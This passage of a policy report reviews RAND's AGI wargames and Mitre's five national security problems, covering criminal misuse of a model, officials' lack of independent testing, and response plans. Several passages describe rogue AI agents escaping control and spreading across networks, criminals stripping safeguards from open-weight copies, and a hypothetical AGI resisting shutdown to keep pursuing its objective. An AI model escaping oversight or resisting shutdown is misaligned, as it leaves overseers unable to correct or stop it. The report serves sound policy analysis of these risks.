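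They therefore wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. A threshold could depend on harm, such as the number of hospitals that turn patients away in a single day. That is fairly easy to count, but people have to suffer before the government acts. A threshold could instead depend on what the AI can do, such as break into a power company's network without human help. This would give an earlier warning, but only to a government able to test for that ability.

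Any threshold that officials set in a quiet year may also look wrong once attacks of every kind have become more common. A threshold that triggers an emergency meeting is probably safer than one that triggers a particular measure. Ministers would then meet automatically and decide what to do.

### Acting against a national champion

The cabinet could tell FlowGPT's developer to check its customers' identities, block suspicious requests or suspend the service. Each of these would hurt a company the state had presented as a national success. According to Shamir and colleagues, acting against a strategic asset meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage.

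If the developer says the misuse is limited and under control, a minister who approved its funding also has a strong reason to believe it, because accepting that account avoids the need for an embarrassing response.

The American players in Two Moonshots often recommended capital investment in AI companies. If the government followed that advice and criminals later misused one of those companies' systems, the President would be in much the same position as the European cabinets.

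The European officials wanted developers to share information regularly, and thought that public funding and procurement would give governments the leverage to make this happen. That seems right, provided the government sets its terms before it pays. During a crisis, a government can't very credibly threaten to cut off a company it has funded, because that would damage its own investment.

The scenario gives these governments a leading domestic AI company, which they mostly lack. *The Geopolitics of AGI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, describes Europe as having no leading frontier AI companies of its own. A European cabinet is therefore more likely to face criminals misusing a foreign model, which would be less embarrassing but would leave it with less influence over the developer.

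### Relying on the developer's word

The officials had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves. They had to rely on the developer's assessment, which was voluntary and possibly biased.

A government in this position learns about attacks mainly from the victims, while the developer can see which accounts use its model and what they ask it to do. But before restricting the model, the cabinet needs to know how many of the attacks would happen without it, and it can't learn that directly from either source. Independent testers could produce a better estimate by giving FlowGPT to one group of hackers and ordinary tools to another group of similar skill, then comparing how often each broke into a copy of a real network. That test requires skilled staff, time and access to the model, all hard to arrange during a crisis.

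CFG finds that the UK has begun to build substantial capacity for this kind of analysis through its AI Security Institute, but that similar capacity on the continent is still emerging. Germany doesn't take part in key international forums on AI safety. European policymakers often depend on outside sources, which makes it harder for them to judge technical claims.

The officials' request for independent technical capacity is unsurprising, because the scenario had deprived them of it and one of the organizations behind the exercise does this work professionally. The request carries more weight because players in a different American scenario, Two Moonshots, made a similar one. Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across its six runs. A government that relies on developers' own accounts could be misled in either direction, since the American company had a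 reason to exaggerate what its AI could do and FlowGPT's developer had a reason to play down the danger.

### After the open-weight model appears

FlowGPT's developer can close a criminal's account or change the model's safeguards for everyone, as long as customers use the model on the developer's computers. It loses both options once criminals have copied the model onto their own machines. Nobody can recall those copies, and the people who run them may be able to remove the model's safeguards.

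As an invented example, suppose that restricting FlowGPT in turn 1 would prevent 80 of every 100 attacks. If the criminals behind 70 of those 80 can switch to the open-weight model in turn 2, the same restriction would prevent only ten. It would cost the national champion at least as much, and perhaps more, because some lawful customers would switch too. A minister who opposed the restriction in turn 1 now has a much better argument, and one who supported it may regret the time the cabinet lost.

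The officials also discussed protecting the likely victims, with proposals for critical infrastructure that ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on critical systems. These measures can conflict, because the people who test a hospital's defenses may want to use the same model as the criminals. A restriction would need an exception for these testers. The cabinet can ask FlowGPT's developer for access, while the American players in Cyber Surprise would have had to steal a Chinese model to try it on their own networks.

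European officials found that national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to attacks that use AI, so the agencies couldn't decide which systems to test or protect first. American players in Robot Insurgency wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure for a similar reason.

The Europeans reached a clearer view on public communication than the Americans had. They found it more useful to give the most exposed organizations specific, practical information than to issue broad warnings or stay silent. Players in Cyber Surprise were less sure, but they had a secret to keep from Beijing. When the attackers are criminals, a hospital that learns how they are getting in can fix the weakness, and the government loses little if the criminals find out.

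Officials disagreed about whether to share intelligence on the threat with only a small circle of trusted countries or with many, including potential adversaries. Criminals with an open-weight model can attack from anywhere, so there is a case for helping every country defend itself. But a hostile intelligence service could also use a description of an unrepaired flaw. When a repair exists, sharing it before the details of the flaw would reduce that risk. Players also found that international negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

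They also saw an opportunity in the crisis, because it brought attention, money and political will that a government could use for lasting preparations. This is close to Predd's view that AGI policy will develop through crises. Using a crisis this way works only if someone has a proposal ready, because ministers' attention may not last as long as it takes to design a new institution.

### When the players run companies and charities

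In the Business and Civil Society scenario, players act as business and civil society leaders rather than government officials and deal with challenges arising from AI, according to the summary of Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026).

The fullest results come from a later report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and three RAND colleagues, 2026). It covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 and combines this scenario with another, called Economic Crisis. The participants came from government, business and civil society, so some of those speaking as company executives may have been officials, and their answers are not a survey of business opinion.

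In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly. Sytsma concludes that this could overwhelm existing safety nets, and that the wider economic and social disruption could outpace every tool the government now has.

Unemployment insurance shows why the speed matters. Most American states pay it for up to 26 weeks, which helps a bookkeeper who loses one job and finds another. If AI can do nearly all bookkeeping, there may be no similar job to find, and the bookkeeper needs a new occupation. If three million people needed new occupations after a year and training programs had room for 300,000 a year, training them all would take a decade, even if nobody else lost a job in the meantime.

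"Every tool" may be too strong, though. In 2020 the US Treasury began paying pandemic relief into people's bank accounts less than three weeks after Congress approved it, so a government can send out money quickly if legislators agree. It is much harder to keep paying for years while income tax receipts fall, or to give people new careers, and payments can replace a lost salary but not a lost profession.

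A scenario called Economic Crisis is likely to prompt discussion of unemployment, just as Two Moonshots prompted discussion of China. So the finding also doesn't show that business leaders worry about jobs while officials worry about China.

### What they could do without the government

Cibralic and colleagues think governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. They looked for measures that businesses and civil society could take under existing laws and market conditions.

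They want the companies that build the most capable models, along with cloud providers and firms that use AI for high-risk purposes, to have dedicated AI risk staff and a formal way to raise an alarm. These companies would also write safety cases, which are documented, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A smaller company could start by naming an executive responsible for AI, listing where it uses AI, sorting those uses by risk and making sure a person can override the system when the consequences are serious.

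Large customers, investors and insurers could make safety a condition of doing business. If an insurer cut a company's annual premium from $1 million to $700,000 because independent testers had examined its AI, the company would save money as long as the testing cost less than $300,000 a year. Such discounts work best for ordinary accidents. Insurers have little experience to draw on when pricing a catastrophe, and a developer can't lose more than it owns, so the largest risks may hardly affect the premium.

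Employers, unions, charities and community groups could retrain people, help them move to other work, strengthen local communities against shocks and provide credible information about AI. But an employer that keeps paying staff whom AI could replace, while its competitors don't, may lose customers and end up cutting more jobs later. Cibralic and colleagues distinguish minimum steps from coordinated ones, and job losses on the scale the players feared would need coordinated steps.

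*Beyond Regulation*, a critique of a RAND report on these roles, agrees that legislation moves too slowly but objects that the report's proposals rely too heavily on companies that use AI and on voluntary corporate governance. The first objection is only partly fair, because Cibralic and colleagues also ask a good deal of AI developers and their investors. The second is stronger, and the European exercises support it. In those exercises, a developer was voluntarily assessing its own risks, but the assessment was no use to officials because they couldn't trust it.

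Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* that leading AI laboratories are also running war games, apparently to prepare for a political revolt against their products. Planning for public anger is sensible, but a company trying to save its business after a disaster isn't a credible source on how dangerous its products are. That is a good reason for unions and professional bodies to be ready to inform people.

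### Comparing the groups

The last row of this table combines the players' warnings with proposals by Cibralic and colleagues.

| | What was the crisis? | Who was expected to act? | What did they want? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American security scenarios** | A Chinese lead, a pandemic or an attack by AI agents | The US government, with help from companies and other countries | Ways to check claims and identify attackers, and plans made in advance |
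| **European officials** | Criminals misusing a model the state had backed | Their own governments, which needed the developer and allies | Agreed thresholds, independent testing and information from developers |
| **Business and civil society** | Lost jobs and social disruption | Companies, investors, insurers, unions and community groups, as well as government | Risk management, market rewards for safety and help for displaced workers |

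The American and European officials both lacked an independent way to judge what an AI system could do, and both wanted to know which infrastructure was vulnerable. These difficulties therefore don't depend on advising a President or managing a rivalry with China. They may still partly result from how the exercises were designed, since RAND helped write all the scenarios and tends to give players too little information.

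The differences are harder to interpret because both the players and the crisis changed between exercises. The Europeans faced criminals and a company their own government had funded, so they had little reason to discuss a war over Taiwan. German ministers playing Robot Insurgency might well ask about China first, and American officials playing the FlowGPT crisis might be just as reluctant to punish a company Washington had funded.

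## What officials lacked and what exists now

RAND's researchers have stopped short of saying that American officials had no ready policy options for a crisis over AGI, though the exercises can easily leave that impression. Sytsma came closest in November 2026, warning that disruption from AGI could outpace every tool the government has, and that it was already raising hard questions policymakers weren't prepared to answer. That warning came from the games on economic and social disruption, so it isn't evidence about a cyberattack or a Chinese lead.

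Two earlier remarks by RAND researchers sound similar but don't report findings. Girven wrote in October 2025 that the exercises explore what happens when AI "outpaces familiar policy options", which describes the problem RAND sets its players, not what they discovered. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers. He wanted plans ready for a loss of control or a Chinese lead, but didn't say that players had looked for such plans and found none.

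The best support comes from Robot Insurgency, which reports that players wanted a plan to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down. The players indicated that the United States "had not done the thinking or built the capabilities" for such a plan. Their judgment concerns one plan for one crisis, and most of them weren't officials. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. Eleven of the 17 officials sat in a single group.

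### Options that players couldn't use

RAND gives players courses of action to choose from, but in Robot Insurgency they could neither judge the proposed shutdown of digital systems nor carry it out.

In Two Moonshots, players readily proposed ways to help American AI companies, and the US government has some idea how to carry them out. But the players had no way to find out whether the claims behind the crisis were true.

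The impression that officials had no options best fits turn 2 of Robot Insurgency, because players had to invent ways to attack the rogue agents.

This difference affects what the government should work on. A planning office could write a dozen new options in a few months, but they would be useless if no agency could contact the machines' owners or tell which machines were dangerous. Most of what players asked for would help them choose or carry out a response someone had already thought of.

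| What was missing | What players wanted | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent knowledge** | Checks on AGI claims, and a quick judgment of whether being first brings a lasting advantage | Two Moonshots |
| | Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, including who owns an agent and whether an attack was an accident | Robot Insurgency |
| | Monitoring of the spread of AI-enabled weapons, and more intelligence and counterintelligence | Viral Uplift |
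| **Means** | Targeted shutdown, backups for critical infrastructure, secure communications, weapons against rogue agents, and ways to deter states from exploiting the crisis | Robot Insurgency |
| | Biological surveillance and early warning | Viral Uplift |
| | A way to obtain or disrupt China's model, and an American equivalent | Cyber Surprise |
| **Arrangements with companies** | A framework for working with AI developers | Two Moonshots |
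| | Access to private AI expertise, and coordination with the makers of robots and other machines | Robot Insurgency |
| **Contacts abroad** | A back channel to China, and a plan for organizing international cooperation quickly | Robot Insurgency |
| **Plans and procedures** | Plans for public messaging, infrastructure shutdowns and continued AI research during a cyberattack, and rules of engagement | Robot Insurgency |
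| | The ability to act faster than normal procedures allow | Two Moonshots |
| | Playbooks for using the new surveillance and intelligence | Viral Uplift |

### Judging AI without relying on its makers

The United States already has a federal body that tests advanced AI, which is a start on what the Two Moonshots players wanted. In August 2024 the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. That September the center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found weaker and less secure than the American models it tested.

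That work would help more with the American company's claim than with China's program, since testers can't examine a system that doesn't exist yet. The agreements with American companies were also voluntary, so a company could withdraw just when the government most wanted to examine its system.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the government lacked the institutional capacity to respond effectively to more general and autonomous AI. The report draws on a September 2025 forum at the US Capitol, where about 80 people from government, industry and research institutions discussed AGI. RAND experts took part, so the report isn't entirely independent confirmation of what RAND's players thought. It describes the government as of January 2026, before AI agents escaped that summer.

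The forum's participants thought the usual benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. A high score on a law school admissions test, for example, is little help in judging whether a system could change a war. The Federation of American Scientists therefore suggests thresholds such as whether a system can automate research and development, work on its own for long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military decisions.

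These thresholds would make the company's claim in Two Moonshots easier to check. Officials could have the system do real AI research for a month and compare its results with those of human researchers, whatever definition of AGI they used. The test would also give them some evidence about a lasting lead, since the extreme outcomes in Sytsma's economic model nearly all involved AI that sped up its own improvement. A month may be too long in a crisis, which is a reason to design the test and recruit the researchers beforehand.

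Hodgson and colleagues recommend expanding both the government's AI expertise and its access to AI. Experts need access so that they don't have to rely on what the company tells them, and officials with access need experts to interpret what they see.

Tracing an attack is a separate skill that the government has practiced for much longer, but it is often slow. After the discovery of the SolarWinds intrusion in December 2020, American agencies took about three weeks to say publicly that the hackers were probably Russian, and four months to formally name Russia's foreign intelligence service. Officials often know more than they announce, but the players in Robot Insurgency had to make recommendations on the day of the attack.

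Players also wanted to capture versions of the rogue AI and study them. If investigators obtained a complete copy, they might be able to match it to a developer's records. That would identify the model but not the person who released it or gave it instructions, and someone who had stolen the model might want investigators to blame its developer. Players wanted to know whether the attack was accidental because identifying the model and its owner would not show whether it had escaped or was following orders.

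Viral Uplift, by Shenk and colleagues, lists proliferation monitoring among the capabilities players proposed. Nuclear inspectors can look for reactors and uranium, which are hard to hide. But an AI model fits on a few hard drives, so agencies may learn more by watching the laboratories, equipment and people that a biological weapon also needs. Better counterintelligence would also make it harder for foreign states to steal American models and research.

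### Shutdowns, backups and early warning

A government can sometimes stop a fleet of robots quickly. In October 2023, California suspended the company Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver after one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless operations across the country. But Cruise knew where its cars were, still controlled them and agreed to stop. In Robot Insurgency, the attackers may control the robots. Players also pointed out that many of the robots may come from abroad, so American officials would need help from foreign manufacturers too.

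A targeted shutdown also depends on knowing which machines to stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the country has five million networked robots and vehicles, and attackers control 5,000 of them. A test finds 90 percent of the compromised machines and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. The government would stop 4,500 compromised machines and leave 500 running. It would also stop about 50,000 harmless ones, so roughly 11 out of 12 shutdowns would be mistakes.

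This could still be far better than stopping all five million, but whether it is good enough depends on the machines. Stopping 50,000 delivery robots by mistake would be a nuisance, while stopping 50,000 pumps or medical devices could kill people. Making the test more accurate might therefore do more good than making the switch faster.

The players' concern about civil rights is also serious, because a government could use shutdown switches against its own citizens. In August 2011, the San Francisco area's transit agency cut off cellphone service in some of its stations to disrupt a planned protest. A government able to stop particular cars, drones or devices could disrupt protests more precisely.

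The danger is smaller if each manufacturer controls the switches for its own products, the government needs a court order outside an emergency, and the public learns of every use. Separate controls would also keep an attacker who stole one company's controls from stopping every machine in the country. But contacting many companies during an attack would slow the government down. There is a good case for accepting that delay for most consumer products and requiring faster controls only for machines that could kill many people.

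In all four runs, players thought attackers might compromise critical infrastructure so badly that the country couldn't easily recover it. They wanted backups for finance, food and health care. Some American banks already do part of this through an industry program called Sheltered Harbor. They store protected copies of customers' account data away from their ordinary networks, so that people could still get their money after an attack. Hospitals are harder to back up because doctors need working scanners, pumps and laboratory equipment as well as patient records. The most useful backup for a hospital may be a practiced way of treating patients without the network.

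One group asked for secure communications. The government has programs that give emergency calls priority on commercial phone networks, but they don't help if the agents control the network. It also has SHARES, a program that uses shortwave radio stations when ordinary communications fail. Shortwave could carry an order from Washington to a state governor, but not the data that thousands of companies would need to find and repair infected computers.

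The highest priority in Viral Uplift was better biological surveillance and early warning. In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began a national program to test wastewater for diseases, which can reveal an outbreak before many people see a doctor. Most such testing looks for known diseases. An AI-generated virus might not match any of the tests, so finding it could require laboratories to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar, which takes more money and computing.

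Getting a warning even a few days earlier could matter a great deal. If infections double every three days, a warning that comes nine days earlier reaches the government when there are an eighth as many cases. The gain would be much smaller if officials spent those nine days deciding whether to believe the warning.

Some of what the players wanted already exists. They asked for flexible ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, and American military planners have long prepared "flexible deterrent options", such as moving ships or aircraft to a region as a warning. Their request makes sense mainly as a call to adapt these options to a crisis in which military networks may be unreliable and Washington also needs Beijing's help. Officials have far less to use against the agents themselves. Vermeer concluded that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread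 around the world.

### Working with the companies

Players in Robot Insurgency weren't sure whether the government should build its own ability to analyze AI models or arrange to use that of AI companies. Many noted that the companies employ most of the people with the necessary skills. The government would also need data from the owners and operators of the affected networks, because it has limited ability to monitor those networks itself.

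The U.S. government has some arrangements for sharing information. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, held a tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with companies in June 2024, before the first year for which Girven counted RAND's exercises. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook that explains how companies can voluntarily report such incidents and what the government will do with the information. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed a center where operators of critical infrastructure could share information about threats to AI security.

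An agreement to report cyberattacks would settle little in Two Moonshots, however, because the company wants government support. The two sides would have to decide what the government gets for its money, who may use the system, how to protect it from Chinese spies and who can order the company to stop. Predd and colleagues found that players wanted a framework for these relations that could grow as the technology became more powerful. Participants in the Capitol forum were skeptical of a traditional "Manhattan Project for AI". The comparison is also a poor guide here because the government owned the wartime atomic bomb project, while private companies own the leading AI models.

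The company that lost control of a rogue AI may know the most about it, but its lawyers might tell employees to say as little as possible. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report many safety problems to a program that NASA runs, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule could encourage AI companies to report an escape within hours. It shouldn't protect companies that ignored earlier warnings, because promising them leniency could make companies more careless.

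### A channel to China

Players in Robot Insurgency wanted a back channel, or discreet line of communication, with China because they would need its help against a rogue AI. The two governments would set up the channel and use it before a crisis so that each understood how the other saw the threat.

American and Chinese officials had already held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026, the two countries' leaders gave instructions to set up further talks, and that September the US government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. RAND's players had asked for a back channel in 2025, but because the talks go back to 2024, their request is not evidence that the exercises led to the announcement.

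Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

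The incident channel is the clearest case in which the United States now has something close to what the players requested. Its value in a crisis depends on details that an announcement doesn't settle, such as who will answer, which events each side should report and how much technical information to send. The two sides may also disagree about what counts as an AI incident. A Chinese laboratory that briefly lost control of an agent might consider the matter closed once it had shut the agent down, while U.S. officials would want to know whether any copies had escaped.

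A channel is also useless if the other side doesn't want to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US Defense Secretary asked to speak to China's defense minister, and Beijing declined. The governments could reduce this risk by using the AI channel regularly for small incidents. Under their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the American and Soviet navies met regularly to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The officers therefore had practice raising complaints before a serious one arose.

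A formal channel doesn't entirely replace a back channel. An official message creates a record, and a government that reports an escaped AI may worry that the other government will publish the report or demand compensation. A back channel lets it ask for help before it is ready to admit fault. But secrecy can let officials hide a danger from their own public and from other countries whose computers are at risk.

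Those countries would also need a way to cooperate, and players wanted a plan for bringing them together quickly. The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with allies that are central to the supply of AI chips and equipment. This would help the government trace and restrict the hardware that agents need, but it wouldn't cover every country where the agents might find a computer to run on.

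### Plans, and who can approve them

The federal government does have plans for large cyberattacks. A 2016 presidential directive made the FBI responsible for investigating them, the Department of Homeland Security for helping victims, and the Director of National Intelligence for supporting both with intelligence. The AI Action Plan of 2025 called for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to add AI to the playbooks that agencies follow after a cyberattack.

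These plans would give officials a place to start in Robot Insurgency, but they aren't a plan for AI that nobody controls. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists found that federal efforts were fragmented and aimed mostly at today's AI, and that the government had yet to develop robust contingency plans for future AI systems that create risks across society. One of its proposals is a coordination center modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together intelligence from many agencies. Such a center could stop two agencies from unknowingly working on the same problem, but it wouldn't give either of them a way to shut down a robot.

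Rules of engagement normally specify when commanders may use force and against whom. The rules that players requested would also have to cover cases such as a rogue AI running on a hospital's computers in Germany, where attacking the AI would mean attacking the hospital and an ally. They would need to specify who can approve such an operation, whether Germany has to agree, and how much damage to the hospital is acceptable. The Defense Department's existing directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover these questions because it deals mainly with weapons the department develops and uses itself.

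At least some players in every run also thought the country would need AI to defend itself against attacks by AI, and wanted a plan to keep research going during the attack. Continuing research could conflict with the plan to isolate data centers, because researchers need the same kind of computers that the agents are looking for. The government and the companies would have to choose in advance which data centers should keep running, and give those the strongest protection.

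Public messaging seems easier, since the government can already send alerts to most cellphones, but people need to trust the alerts. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones. In Robot Insurgency, the agents might send false alerts deliberately. A messaging plan therefore needs a second source, such as local radio, that people know to check.

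The aggressive response that some Two Moonshots players favored would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Some only cause delay, but others give someone a chance to notice that the President is about to act on a mistake. In August 1964, Congress authorized military force in Vietnam three days after reports of a second attack on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin. That attack almost certainly never happened. A false claim about AGI could lead to a similar error.

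Planning can reduce the conflict between speed and caution, because lawyers, legislators and engineers can examine a proposal before anyone needs to use it. Chorev and Predd argue that some ideas that seem infeasible or unnecessary today will look urgent in hindsight. This is a good reason to debate such ideas early but a weaker reason to adopt them early, since the same argument could support almost any emergency power.

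Congress could also grant a power that expires. For example, it might let the President isolate a data center for 72 hours and then require a judge's approval to continue. An emergency power is unlikely to end on time if the President alone can extend it. Presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since Jimmy Carter declared it in 1979.

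## The five national security problems RAND uses to sort the consequences

Each plan or tool that players asked for addresses a particular crisis, but a government choosing among them, or writing a defense strategy, needs a broader view of what AGI could do. To provide that view, Mitre and Predd published a list of five "hard national security problems" in February 2025: wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts able to make weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability on the way to AGI. On March 25, Mitre presented the list to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee as a rubric for judging how well the next National Defense Strategy prepared for AGI.

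### One announcement, five problems

Mitre opened with a hypothetical in which a leading AI company announces that its next model can supply, on demand, the work of a million programmers, all as good as the top 1 percent of the profession. If the world has about 30 million professional programmers, the top 1 percent is only 300,000 people, spread across thousands of employers. The company could put the equivalent of more than three times as many on one job. Mitre said this could significantly disrupt the balance between attack and defense in cyberspace. He didn't say which side would gain, and the model could repair flaws as well as exploit them.

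That one announcement could raise all five problems.

A wonder weapon is a capability that appears suddenly and gives its owner a decisive advantage. Mitre describes a crippling first cyberattack, which he calls a "splendid first cyber strike", adapting a phrase from nuclear strategy. A million expert programmers might find a way into every system that a rival's hackers use and disable them all within an hour. The rival would still have its missiles, so winning in cyberspace wouldn't necessarily win a war. But Mitre thinks such an advantage could upset the military balance in key regions, spread dangerous weapons and speed up the race for AGI.

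A systemic shift is slower, and depends more on who uses the model best than on who has it first. Mitre cites *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a 2010 book by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, for the view that adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough. Britain, for example, built the first true aircraft carriers, but by the Second World War the American and Japanese navies were using them more effectively.

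AGI could affect several contests on which military power depends. One is between hiding and finding. AGI might pick out submarines in the noise of the ocean, or create decoys that make them harder to find. Another is between precision and mass, since AGI might make a few missiles extremely accurate or coordinate thousands of cheap drones. It could also help a general control every unit from headquarters, or help units fight well on their own. AGI could favor either side in each case, so it is hard to know in advance which armies would lose most.

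Mitre calls the danger from nonexperts the "malicious mentor". Unlike a textbook, a mentor can tell a particular person why their last attempt failed and what to try next. Mitre accepts that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he thinks that related technologies are lowering the practical barriers and that AI agents may carry out some of the tasks themselves. The gap is narrowest for malicious software, because the weapon is code, which the million programmers could write.

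An artificial entity is an AI that acts independently enough to count as a global actor. Mitre imagines an AGI with advanced programming skills that can "break out of the box" and operate across networks beyond human control. It might be misaligned, acting in ways its designers or operators didn't intend. In the extreme case, its objective would give it a reason to resist shutdown. An agent told to keep a company's website running can't do so once someone switches it off, so it might try to prevent that even if it had no fear of death or hostility toward people.

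Instability can arise even if nobody ever builds AGI, because rivals respond to what they believe about the race. Mitre argues that beliefs about whether AGI is feasible, and whether being first brings an advantage, could matter as much as the technology itself. In the late 1950s, for example, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. Fear of this "missile gap" helped justify a larger American buildup, but by late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead. A false announcement about a million programmers could have a similar effect.

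### Where the five problems came from

RAND didn't derive the list from its exercises alone. Mitre and Predd's paper appeared before the Robot Insurgency runs began in spring 2025, and eight months before the first after-action report. Girven's count of exercises covers the year up to October 2025, so RAND was probably already running some sessions in late 2024, and these may have influenced the list. But by then RAND's wider research on AGI had been under way for about a year. Mitre told the senators that "our work" had revealed the problems and didn't single out the games.

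Some of the ideas are also older than RAND's initiative. Mitre took the point about adoption from Horowitz and cited the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's July 2023 Senate testimony for the one about loss of control. Earlier games were therefore at most one of several sources.

RAND already had the list when it ran Robot Insurgency, so players' worries about uncontrolled AI in that scenario are not independent confirmation that the problem belongs on the list. Players provide better evidence about the list when they repeatedly raise a problem it leaves out.

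### Which problems the scenarios cover

The published scenarios cover the five problems unevenly. The table lists each scenario under the problem at the center of its crisis, although most involve more than one.

| Problem | Scenarios centered on it | Where else it comes up | How well exercised |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wonder weapons** | Cyber Surprise (6 runs) | Two Moonshots, as a fear of what a Chinese lead would bring | Well, but only for a cyber weapon |
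| **Systemic shifts in power** | None | Two Moonshots, and the economic and business scenarios | Hardly at all |
| **Nonexperts with dangerous weapons** | Viral Uplift (10 runs), FlowGPT (3 sessions) | | Well, although some of the actors are states or skilled criminals |
| **Artificial entities** | Robot Insurgency (4 runs) | | Fairly well, but only after the agents have spread worldwide |
| **Instability** | Two Moonshots (6 runs) | Cyber Surprise, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift | Often, but with no team playing China |

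The gap under systemic shifts exists because RAND sets its crises only a year or so ahead, while a shift in military or economic power may take decades. No single event would force the National Security Council to decide what to do about the declining value of submarines, for example. A scenario could instead have players decide what to stop buying in three successive annual defense budgets, with AGI making some weapons less useful each time.

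The 26 games on economic and social disruption come closest to this, but their players worried mainly about workers losing their jobs. The economic worry in a systemic shift is instead that one country might grow so much faster than its rivals that it could afford a far larger army. Girven's nine scenarios include some that RAND hasn't published in detail, so the coverage may be better than the table shows.

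### When solving one problem worsens another

In a talk in June 2025, Mitre stressed that progress on one of the problems could unintentionally make another worse.

Suppose Washington fears that China will soon have a cyber wonder weapon, so it speeds up American work on AGI to get there first. AI companies then have less time for testing and are more likely to release an AI they can't control. Beijing sees the American program accelerating and has to consider sabotaging it, which increases instability. If hurried engineers also leave the model poorly protected, a thief could steal it and sell it to people who want help making weapons.

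Whether racing is still worthwhile depends on how the dangers compare. With invented numbers, suppose racing changes the chances of three disasters as follows.

| | No race | Race |
|---|---|---|
| **A rival gets a wonder weapon first** | 20% | 10% |
| **A war starts over AGI** | 5% | 10% |
| **People lose control of an AI** | 2% | 6% |

An official who thinks only about wonder weapons will want to race, because racing halves that risk. But if each of the three disasters would do 100 units of harm, racing lowers the expected harm only from 27 to 26. If the rival's weapon would do half as much harm as each of the other disasters, perhaps because nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion, racing is a mistake because it raises the expected harm from 17 to 21. The official can use the list to check that all three rows are filled in, but not to determine how bad each disaster would be.

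Abraham and colleagues at RAND built a game-theory model that includes several of the five problems. In the model, the advantage of being first is the reason to accelerate, while uncontrolled AGI, misuse by nonexperts and war between great powers are reasons not to. They conclude that the incentives will probably continue to favor acceleration. Root finds that adding wonder weapons to a model of the race makes the race more competitive and less stable.

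One of the main concerns in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Large numbers of fast autonomous weapons, such as small drones, might disable a country's nuclear weapons or the systems its leaders use to command them. As such attacks become more feasible, every nuclear power has to assume it could lose its arsenal. A race would make this more dangerous by raising tensions and reducing the chance of cooperation. The paper concludes that the number of different risks is a strong reason not to race.

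Weisiger and Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike apply here too. But drones can be destabilizing even if they can't destroy a country's nuclear arsenal. A country that fears for its arsenal might give field commanders authority to launch, or plan to launch on the first warning, and either precaution makes an accidental nuclear war more likely. The argument against racing is therefore stronger if it rests on this fear than if it rests on what drones can destroy.

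Holding back also has risks. If the United States slowed its AGI program and China didn't, the United States might avoid an accident at home but face a Chinese wonder weapon. American officials could insist on inspections to make sure that China slowed down too, but inspectors would learn where the chips are, and that information could be used to bomb them.

Restricting access to a model creates a similar conflict. Giving it to everyone speeds adoption but also lets malicious people use it. Limiting it to a few approved users makes it harder for nonexperts to get help with a weapon, but excludes some of the hospitals, small manufacturers and army units that might benefit. The country may then adopt AGI more slowly and fare worse in a systemic shift.

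Protecting AI models from theft would reduce the danger from both rivals and nonexperts, but a rival that can't see what an American laboratory is doing may assume the worst. The United States could partly offset this by telling China about its safety tests without revealing how the models work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, helps explain why such conflicts persist. It distinguishes "tame" problems, which have clear boundaries and tests of success, from "wicked" ones, which are open-ended and whose solutions often have unintended consequences. Repairing a known flaw in an AI company's network is tame, but stopping employees from stealing the model while letting them work productively is wicked. Likewise, engineers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but getting many countries to prevent the spread of dangerous models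 is much harder.

Some of Mitre's own advice involves the same trade-offs. In the video that accompanies the testimony, Mitre urges the government to look for military uses of AI, including possible paths to a wonder weapon, and to let military personnel experiment with the technology. The experiments would help the United States adopt AI and recognize a rival's weapon sooner. But China would struggle to distinguish American research on how such a weapon might work from an attempt to build one.

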